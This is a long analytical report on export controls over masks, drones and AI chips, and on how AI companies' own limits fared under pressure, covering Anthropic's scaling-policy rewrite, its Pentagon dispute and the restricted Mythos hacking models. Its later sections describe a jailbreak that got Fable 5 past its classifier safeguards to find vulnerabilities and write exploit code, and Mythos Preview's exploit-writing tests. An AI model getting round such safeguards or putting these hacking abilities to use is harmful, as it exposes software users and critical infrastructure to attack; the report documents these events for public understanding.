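Scarcity at home explains much of this record. Governments held on to masks because their own hospitals were running out, and American generals wanted to keep their ATACMS. China is an even better test of this explanation because its shortage eased while other countries' shortages were getting worse. In January and February 2020, Chinese buyers were importing masks from around the world. After China's first wave passed, its factories sold masks abroad, and customs officials counted 3.86 billion leaving the country between 1 March and 4 April.

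India's handling of hydroxychloroquine is harder to explain this way. India was a major producer of the malaria drug and restricted its export on 25 March 2020, three days before FDA authorized it for COVID-19. On 4 April it removed the remaining exceptions to the restriction. On 6 April President Trump raised the possibility of retaliation, and the next day India agreed to supply countries badly hit by the epidemic. India's stocks can't have changed much in those three days, but it had come under more pressure from a powerful customer.

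Scarcity also cannot explain controls that a government aims at one buyer. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) dates the US restrictions on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China to 7 October 2022. Their purpose was to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for advanced AI with military uses, not to meet American companies' own need for chips, so a large surplus would not have removed the reason for them. To predict whether a control will loosen or tighten, a forecaster needs to know how the exporter regards the buyer as well as how much it has in stock.

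The scarcity argument applies poorly to software, because a company can share a copy of a program and still have the original. But the chips that run AI models can be in short supply, and the American rules now account for this.

### Large drones and AI chips

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a 1987 agreement through which 35 countries coordinate their export controls on missiles and drones. It is not a treaty, and each member decides for itself which licences to grant. Members apply a strong presumption of denial to the strictest category, which covers any missile or drone that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These limits were meant for missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, but they also cover large drones such as the American Reaper.

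China is not a member of the Missile Technology Control Regime, and by the mid-2010s its companies were selling armed drones to Middle Eastern countries that could not get American ones. The United States first tried to persuade the other members to relax the limits on drones, but the group works by consensus and did not agree. On 24 July 2020 the White House announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour, which include most large American drones, as if they were in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department went further and began reviewing exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, without the presumption of denial that applies to missiles.

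Supporters argued that the old interpretation of the limits had not kept drones out of the Middle East and had only given the sales to China. Critics feared that other members would reinterpret the limits for their own products, perhaps including missiles. Competition from China explains the change well but gives only a rough starting date, since Chinese sales had been growing for years. Permission to sell also did not guarantee delivery. In November 2020 the Trump administration told Congress that it planned to sell up to 18 large drones to the United Arab Emirates, but the Emirates suspended talks on the wider arms deal in December 2021.

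The rules on AI chips for China changed more abruptly. Nvidia, the leading maker, had designed a slower chip called the H20 to stay within the American limits. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia it would need a licence anyway, and the company warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for chips and commitments it could no longer use. On 14 July, 96 days later, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. The commerce secretary linked the reversal to a trade deal in which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales.

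The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the three months to late October. A forecast based only on the American decision to allow sales would have greatly overestimated deliveries.

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much faster chip, if the government received 25 percent. The rule of 15 January 2026 put this into effect 38 days later. The Bureau judges chips by their total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The rule allows case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 if their memory is also slow enough.

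A company applying for a licence to sell chips to China must certify that the sales will not delay any American order or divert factory capacity from American customers. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the company has sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also test the chips before they leave the country. The first two conditions effectively make chip scarcity in the United States part of the licensing test. Meeting all the conditions only qualifies a company for a review, and officials can still refuse the licence.

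The decisions that loosened a control compare as follows:

| Case | Clock starts | Decision | Time to decision | Delivery or first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German anti-tank weapons and Stingers | Invasion, 24 February 2022 | 26 February 2022 | 2 days | 4 days later, according to *BILD* |
| ATACMS, shorter range | Invasion | No official date | Less than 600 days | Ukraine had used it by 17 October 2023 |
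| ATACMS, 300 kilometres | Invasion | Aid package, 12 March 2024 | 747 days | At most 43 days later |
| ATACMS strikes deep inside Russia | Invasion | 17 November 2024 | 997 days | 2 days later |
| Nvidia H20 for China | Licence requirement, 9 April 2025 | Promise of licences, 14 July 2025 | 96 days | Very few sales by late October 2025 |
| Nvidia H200 for China | Trump's announcement, 8 December 2025 | Rule, 15 January 2026 | 38 days | Each sale still needed a licence |

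When weapons took a long time to arrive, nearly all of that time was spent making the decision, and delivery took days or weeks. The two chip periods start from a government's own action, so they measure how long bargaining and paperwork took.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A Chinese company can use chips without importing them. It can rent computing time over the internet from a data centre in, say, Malaysia, or set up a subsidiary there that buys the chips. The United States tried early on to close the second route. Since November 2023 it has required a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, wherever the chips end up, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

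A change in a different rule then created confusion. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a worldwide licensing system for chips that also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. That May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework. Some people took this to mean that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries could now buy chips freely. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes a year in which these subsidiaries could get chips, with no public count of how many they got.

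On 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance insisting that the 2023 requirement had applied all along. The guidance did not make data centres switch off chips they already had. If the Bureau was right about the law, its own unclear announcement had weakened the requirement for a year, though no one had decided to lift it.

Renting remained possible until the rule of 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H200s, a small number for training a leading AI model. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites. The limit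 also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because officials think buyers there are more likely to pass them on. It exempts companies headquartered in the United States if their suppliers file reports, and it also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. The rule formally abolishes most of the January 2025 framework, including the control on model weights, which the government had never enforced.

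A scandal involving Nvidia may have affected the timing of the US rule on remote access to AI chips, but it can hardly explain the rule's content. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. However, *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* (The Information) indicates that officials had been working on the rule for some time. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that the House of Representatives had already voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the rental loophole.

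There are also signs of a dispute inside the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's official announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. One expert told Stan that he had never seen another agency write the Bureau's rules.

Closing the rental route took more than four years from the first chip controls, whereas mask bans took five to ten weeks. This is probably partly because officials had to work out how to define and measure rented computing, while customs officers already know how to stop a box of masks. Data-centre operators and chipmakers also had a lot of money at stake. Even controls on physical goods can be evaded, as the Nvidia computers in Russian drones show.

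In early December 2026, the controls combined a looser policy on some sales to China with a tighter one on Chinese companies abroad. Under the January rule, a company could ask for case-by-case review to ship H200s to a customer in Shanghai, but would face a presumption of denial for sending the same chips to that customer's subsidiary in Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes does not include an end to the January policy. The public can comment on the new rule until 19 January 2027, and the Bureau can then revise it. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until 17 February to get a licence, so the rule's effect on the computing power those companies can rent will not be clear before then.

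## What happened to AI companies' own limits under pressure?

AI companies have given up several of their best-known limits, some within months of a competitor's move and others after years of gradual pressure. The main exception is Anthropic, which in February 2026 refused to let the American military use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and was still refusing seven months later. But the Pentagon signed an agreement with OpenAI within hours of cutting Anthropic off, so the refusal restrained Anthropic much more than it did the military.

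### A rival's move: LaMDA and Bard

Google presented LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, in May 2021, eighteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of its engineers wanted to open it to the public, but executives held it back, mainly because false or offensive answers could damage a company people trusted for search results. By August 2022 Google was letting small groups try LaMDA, but only in a few narrow demonstrations.

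OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot based on LaMDA, called Bard, on 6 February 2023. Google opened it to people on a waiting list in the United States and Britain on 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release. Google must have made the decision before announcing it, so the permission delay was at most 68 days and the fielding delay was at least 43.

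Computing power was an obstacle as well as caution. Bard first ran on a smaller version of LaMDA that needed less of it, so that Google could serve many people at once. The worry about false answers was also justified, as Bard's first advertisement contained a mistake about a space telescope. LaMDA had probably not become much more reliable in ten weeks, but millions of people were now using a competitor's chatbot. Google could therefore lose customers by waiting, and waiting would no longer keep the public away from such systems.

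### Erosion: the bans on military work

OpenAI's usage policy banned military uses of its models until January 2024. The company then removed that ban but still told customers not to use its models to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency.

In June 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. The promise came after thousands of employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google dropped both commitments in February 2025. Its executives argued that democracies should lead in AI amid global competition, and that companies and governments should work together to achieve this.

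Neither change closely followed a shock, since Russia had invaded Ukraine almost two years before OpenAI's change and three years before Google's. Competition probably mattered too. When Google gave up its pledge after six years and eight months, American defence agencies had been using Claude for about three months. Each company that accepts military customers increases what a competitor loses by refusing them and makes that refusal less effective.

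### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, and matched them with safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic said it would pause training or delay release if a model was about to reach a level before the matching safeguards were ready. In May 2025 the company could no longer show that the risk from its newest model was low, so it activated its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, which includes filters that block dangerous questions about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic did not need to pause because these safeguards were ready.

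On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0, which has no promise to pause. The company still commits to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. But stricter measures, such as security that could stop a foreign government from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months.

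Anthropic (2026) explained the change by saying that it had expected clearer evidence of danger. Its models now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Governments had also done less than the company hoped. One company might be unable to build some of the safeguards needed at higher levels, since a RAND study had judged the strictest standard of security "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would defeat the policy's purpose.

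Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it as the correction of a design mistake. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop work, perhaps for years, so there was strong pressure to conclude that it had not. Karnofsky also doubted that stopping alone would make anyone safer. Some competitors would see a pause as an opportunity, and because the evidence was so ambiguous, the public might think Anthropic was raising a false alarm. He argued that ambitious but achievable goals had worked better, citing the filters against weapons questions, which exist partly because the policy pushed many teams to make them work.

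Critics replied that people had relied on the promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, had scolded a sceptic for failing to notice the clear commitment to pause. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that companies should still be held accountable for breaking promises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the AI companies, said he had never believed the policy. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it had to act on the old promise, but concluded that its experiment in governing itself was over.

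Anthropic's promise had always contained an exception, which grew over time, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Version 3.0 goes further by letting Anthropic be the first to pass a threshold without those safeguards.

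Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They came to prefer an honest admission to a promise it would not keep. That seems reasonable, but the critics are also right that Anthropic broke a promise. It had written that it would pause, its staff had repeated this to outsiders, and Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for the impression it gave.

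The change did not release any finished model that Anthropic had been holding back, and the company kept its existing safeguards. Anthropic removed the promise 29 months after making it, before it had ever forced a pause, so nobody will learn whether the company would have kept it. The Pentagon's ultimatum about Claude came on the same day as the new policy but can't have caused it, since Karnofsky had started pushing for the change about a year earlier. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions by 8 July, compared with only three between September 2023 and version 3.0, though a revision does not necessarily weaken the policy.

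### Pledges at other companies

Williams and Freund had warned that other companies might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause if their systems became too dangerous, and called this "moving the goalposts".

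Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on the reviewers' judgement, and the panel includes several prominent researchers who are very worried about advanced AI. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey, and Mistral objected that the method penalizes companies that publish their models for others to inspect and adapt. The finding about pause commitments is more reliable than the grades because anyone can compare the old and new policies. However, it does not show that the others copied Anthropic, since all four companies faced the same competition.

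Counting broken promises would be a poor way to measure how careful each company is, because a company that never promised to pause has no such promise to weaken. Anthropic broke a well-known commitment and still received the best grade.

### State demand: two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through the software company Palantir, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using a special version, Claude Gov. Its terms were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly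 see how the military used the model.

The Pentagon accepted those terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, while discussing a new military AI platform, it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two.

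Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the company's limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that today's best AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance because the law had fallen behind AI. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. If he is right about reliability, the lack of a suitable model held back autonomous weapons more than the contract did. Mass surveillance comes closer to being a held-back capability, because the data is for sale and a language model can already search and summarize it.

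The dispute became more bitter after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about such an operation made him doubt whether the company would keep its software running. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei said it had never objected to a particular military operation. It is unclear from the reports what Claude did in the raid, but a raid by human soldiers would not in itself break either limit.

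Six days after the raid, Hegseth issued his "any lawful use" instruction. In late February the dispute came to a head within a few days:

- **23 February.** Elon Musk's company xAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, which gave the military another possible supplier before the deadline it was about to set.
- **24 February.** Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He nevertheless gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.
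- **26 February.** Amodei refused. He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential to national security.
- **27 February.** More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation. OpenAI reached its agreement the same day.
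- **28 February.** The United States went to war with Iran.
- **4 March.** Anthropic received formal notice of the designation in two letters, each based on a different law.

The letters were much narrower than Hegseth's announcement that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of military contracts, and a government lawyer later accepted in court that contractors could use Claude for other work. Even so, Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more.

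### Does OpenAI's contract keep the same limits?

OpenAI said its agreement protected the same two limits and added a third, against using AI for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it claimed that the contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's.

The published wording is weaker than that suggests. The Pentagon may use the models for "all lawful purposes", but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This clause forbids only what the government's own rules already forbid. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause may not cover some weapons. Anthropic's contract ruled out lethal autonomous warfare regardless of Pentagon policy.

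OpenAI's technical safeguards look stronger than Anthropic's on paper. OpenAI keeps its models in the cloud, where it runs its own safety filters and can check whether the military is breaking the company's limits. It also has security-cleared engineers working with the government. Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to respect its terms. OpenAI also argues that a cloud model cannot power a fully autonomous weapon, because the model would have to run on the weapon. This argument is convincing for a drone flying through heavy jamming, as in Ukraine, but a weapon with a reliable connection could in principle receive its instructions from a distant data centre.

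The surveillance clause changed within days. The original banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information only to the extent that existing law did. On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The new ban covers Amodei's example, so it limits something he believes the law allows, though there is still room to argue about what is deliberate. The Pentagon also agreed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

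OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it signed, so later changes would not loosen its limits. The excerpt it published only partly supports this. The passage on weapons testing gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but the clause on human control mentions Pentagon policy without a date. This began to matter on 5 June, when Trump ordered a review of the directive. If the Pentagon removed a requirement for human control, it and OpenAI could disagree about which version of the policy applied.

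### Claude in the Iran war

The war began the day after the government announced that it was abandoning Claude, but the military did not stop using the model immediately. On 5 March Amodei promised to keep supplying it, at nominal cost and with help from Anthropic's engineers, so that troops would not lose it "in the middle of major combat operations". The next day the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, which allowed some use until early September.

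Claude's role in the war is less certain. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among its military uses, without tying them to Iran. Press reports relayed by Sputnik did link Claude to the choice of targets in Iran, through the Maven Smart System. These reports are plausible because Claude was already part of the military's software, but they do not establish how much officers relied on it or whether any particular strike depended on its output.

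Using AI to help choose targets would not necessarily break Anthropic's limits. A weapon is not fully autonomous if officers review a suggested target and decide whether to attack, even if they review it badly. A rule against autonomous weapons would therefore probably have allowed Israel's reported use of Lavender.

### The courts divide

Anthropic sued over both letters on 9 March and won first in California, where Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on 26 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* accepted that the Pentagon could stop using Claude. The legal question was whether it could also punish the company. On 27 August the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. By then the government had dropped its main argument, that Anthropic could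 secretly interfere with Claude once the military had installed it. The government had also kept negotiating after the designation, and an official had written that the two sides were "very close", which is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

The appeals court in Washington handled the other letter, which relied on a broader law from 2018. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a war. The war therefore helped the government in court, but it does not explain the ultimatum, which came before the war began.

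On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny explains that the majority read the law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to do what the military wants, even with good intentions. Anthropic had no remote switch to turn Claude off, but it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the military cannot use old versions forever. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson argued that the law was meant for deliberate and deceptive sabotage. She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the government's terms or risk the same label.

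On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. Even a complete victory would only make it less damaging for a company to refuse such a demand, and the Pentagon still would not have to buy Claude.

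### Did the forbidden uses follow?

Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's access to AI need separate clocks:

| Limit or access | Clock starts | What happened | Elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google withholds its chatbot | ChatGPT released, 30 November 2022 | Bard opened, 21 March 2023 | 111 days |
| Google's pledge on weapons | Pledge made, June 2018 | Dropped, February 2025 | 6 years 8 months |
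| Anthropic's promise to pause | Promise made, September 2023 | Replaced, 24 February 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| Anthropic's two limits on military use | Ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | Still refusing on 25 September 2026 | More than 7 months |
| Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI | Ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | Agreement, 27 February 2026 | 3 days |

Anthropic's limits are a censored case. They count as a restraint that held when forecasting what Anthropic would do, but the last row is the relevant one for forecasting whether the military would have a capable model without Anthropic's terms. Hegseth had told Anthropic on 24 February that he had many other suppliers to choose from. Lockheed Martin, a contractor, expected little disruption because it did not depend on any single company's language model, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk*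 (2026).

Replacing Claude required more than a signed agreement. OpenAI had to install its models on a new network, and it had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready. The Pentagon gave itself six months to remove Claude, which suggests it expected the change to take a while. In August it was also discussing using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, so officials evidently did not regard the available models as interchangeable.

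It is much less clear whether the military went on to do what Anthropic had forbidden. Neither OpenAI's agreement nor the reports of Claude's use in Iran show that it did. But surveillance programmes and weapons are usually secret, and even Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so the lack of public evidence is only weak reassurance. An offensive, fully autonomous weapon would also have needed government authorization and a reliable model, as well as a willing supplier. Just Security's July 2026 analysis found that the United States did not authorize such weapons, and Amodei's doubts about reliability apply to other companies' models too.

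The remaining protection against surveillance depends on how the term is defined. The Pentagon told OpenAI that it considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. Amodei was concerned about the legal purchase of data on millions of people, which officials might not call surveillance. OpenAI's added clause covers such purchases if the tracking is deliberate, but it applies only to the military's use of OpenAI's models, not to the Pentagon's agreement with xAI.

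## How long did the strongest hacking models stay restricted?

Six weeks after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic withheld a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was too good at breaking into computers. The company announced the model on 7 April 2026 and gave it to about 50 organisations. Sixty-three days later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with filters that blocked most hacking work. The US government intervened within three days, and customers lost access to the new model until 1 July. In early December the less restricted version was still open only to vetted users, though by then both individuals and organisations could apply.

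### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code that uses it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

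Defenders want the same skill because they need to know about a flaw before they can fix it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered up to $100 million of free use. Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public, but an equally powerful later model could be released publicly once the company had built safeguards that detected and blocked the most dangerous output.

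Anthropic meant the restriction to give defenders a head start but did not expect the lead to last. Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that, by most assessments, China either already had such models or would have them in just under a year.

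Finding flaws was quicker than fixing them. By early June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious ones, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck. A published patch can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows. The model wrote its first demonstration exploit within 31 minutes and crashed the system using 18 of the 21 flaws. An organisation that takes a month to install an update would be exposed for nearly all of that month.

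### Which defenders got in?

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. Many supply power, water or health care, or maintain software that such suppliers use. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Organisations had spent the previous two months lobbying for access, according to Axios.

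The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American power plants, banks and government networks, had to wait longer than many companies for access to Mythos Preview. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA had no access, although the National Security Agency (NSA) was already using the model even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. CISA had lost more than a third of its workforce, but it is unclear whether that slowed it down. Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026) reported that the agency got full access around 10 June, about nine weeks after the launch. The White House had still not set clear rules for using the model, so access alone did not determine when CISA could start using it.

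Axios relayed a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers at the NSA to help the agency use Mythos for offensive cyber operations. So while the restriction kept the model from most attackers, at least one government that hacks other countries had access to it.

### OpenAI vets people and not just organisations

OpenAI had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February. On 14 April, a week after Anthropic's announcement, it extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI argued that no company should decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It preferred objective tests that it could gradually automate, such as identity checks. One of its executives told federal officials that this would let in organisations like local water utilities,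 according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product*.

By May OpenAI had three levels of access. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit and a dummy server to test it on, but will not attack a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to a smaller group that protects critical infrastructure, will also build an attack on a live target named by the tester.

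OpenAI expected the first GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than the ordinary model, but not to be much better at hacking. The public already had access to most of the model's hacking skill behind filters, so this restriction resembled the deliberate error in civilian GPS, which military users could remove with a key. Anthropic judged in April that its filters were not good enough for this approach, so it withheld the whole model. OpenAI's approach reached far more defenders but relied more on identity checks, which establish who someone is more easily than what they intend.

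### The public gets a filtered version

Anthropic made a similar division on 9 June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation for dangerous work in areas such as hacking and biology. If they detect any, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that someone who got slightly past them would probably still not reach anything dangerous.

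Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level abilities generally. Work on safeguards must have been well advanced by then, since Anthropic had doubled the staff on it in the month before launch, and internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the filters. The June release of Fable 5 gave the public the model's programming and research skills, but classifiers blocked access to its hacking skill. Anthropic did not release that skill, the held-back capability in this case, to the public in June or in the next five months.

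No attack or other shock prompted the release. Anthropic had made better safeguards its condition for release, but it also had commercial reasons to hurry. It charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), and had recently filed confidentially to go public.

### The order of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government letter that imposed export controls on its two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order barred every foreign national inside or outside the United States from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement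 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the controls could apply even within Anthropic's San Francisco office.

The order covered only foreign users of the two models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers, including Americans.

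The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. It led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* says officials were reportedly also alarmed by possible Chinese access to Mythos and by a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy.

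Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to powerful new models before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order also prohibited mandatory licensing of new models, but the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for these two.

### Why the NSA's testers lost Mythos 5

The order also took a tool away from the government's own hackers, the NSA's red teams, which try to break into American networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does. The teams had been using Mythos on classified systems. A US official said their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. When Anthropic withdrew Mythos 5 from the project, the teams had no separate permission to use it.

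Other parts of the NSA may have been able to keep using earlier versions. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, and CISA still had it a few days later, so some vetted defenders probably lost only the newest model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* reports that by August the NSA was using versions of Mythos again, to test the defences of American military networks and to see whether it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

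### Did one jailbreak justify the order?

Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed it by the evening of 14 June, and nearly 150 had signed within days. The signatories argued that the order took the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". They said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and the Chinese model Kimi could all do what had alarmed Amazon's researchers.

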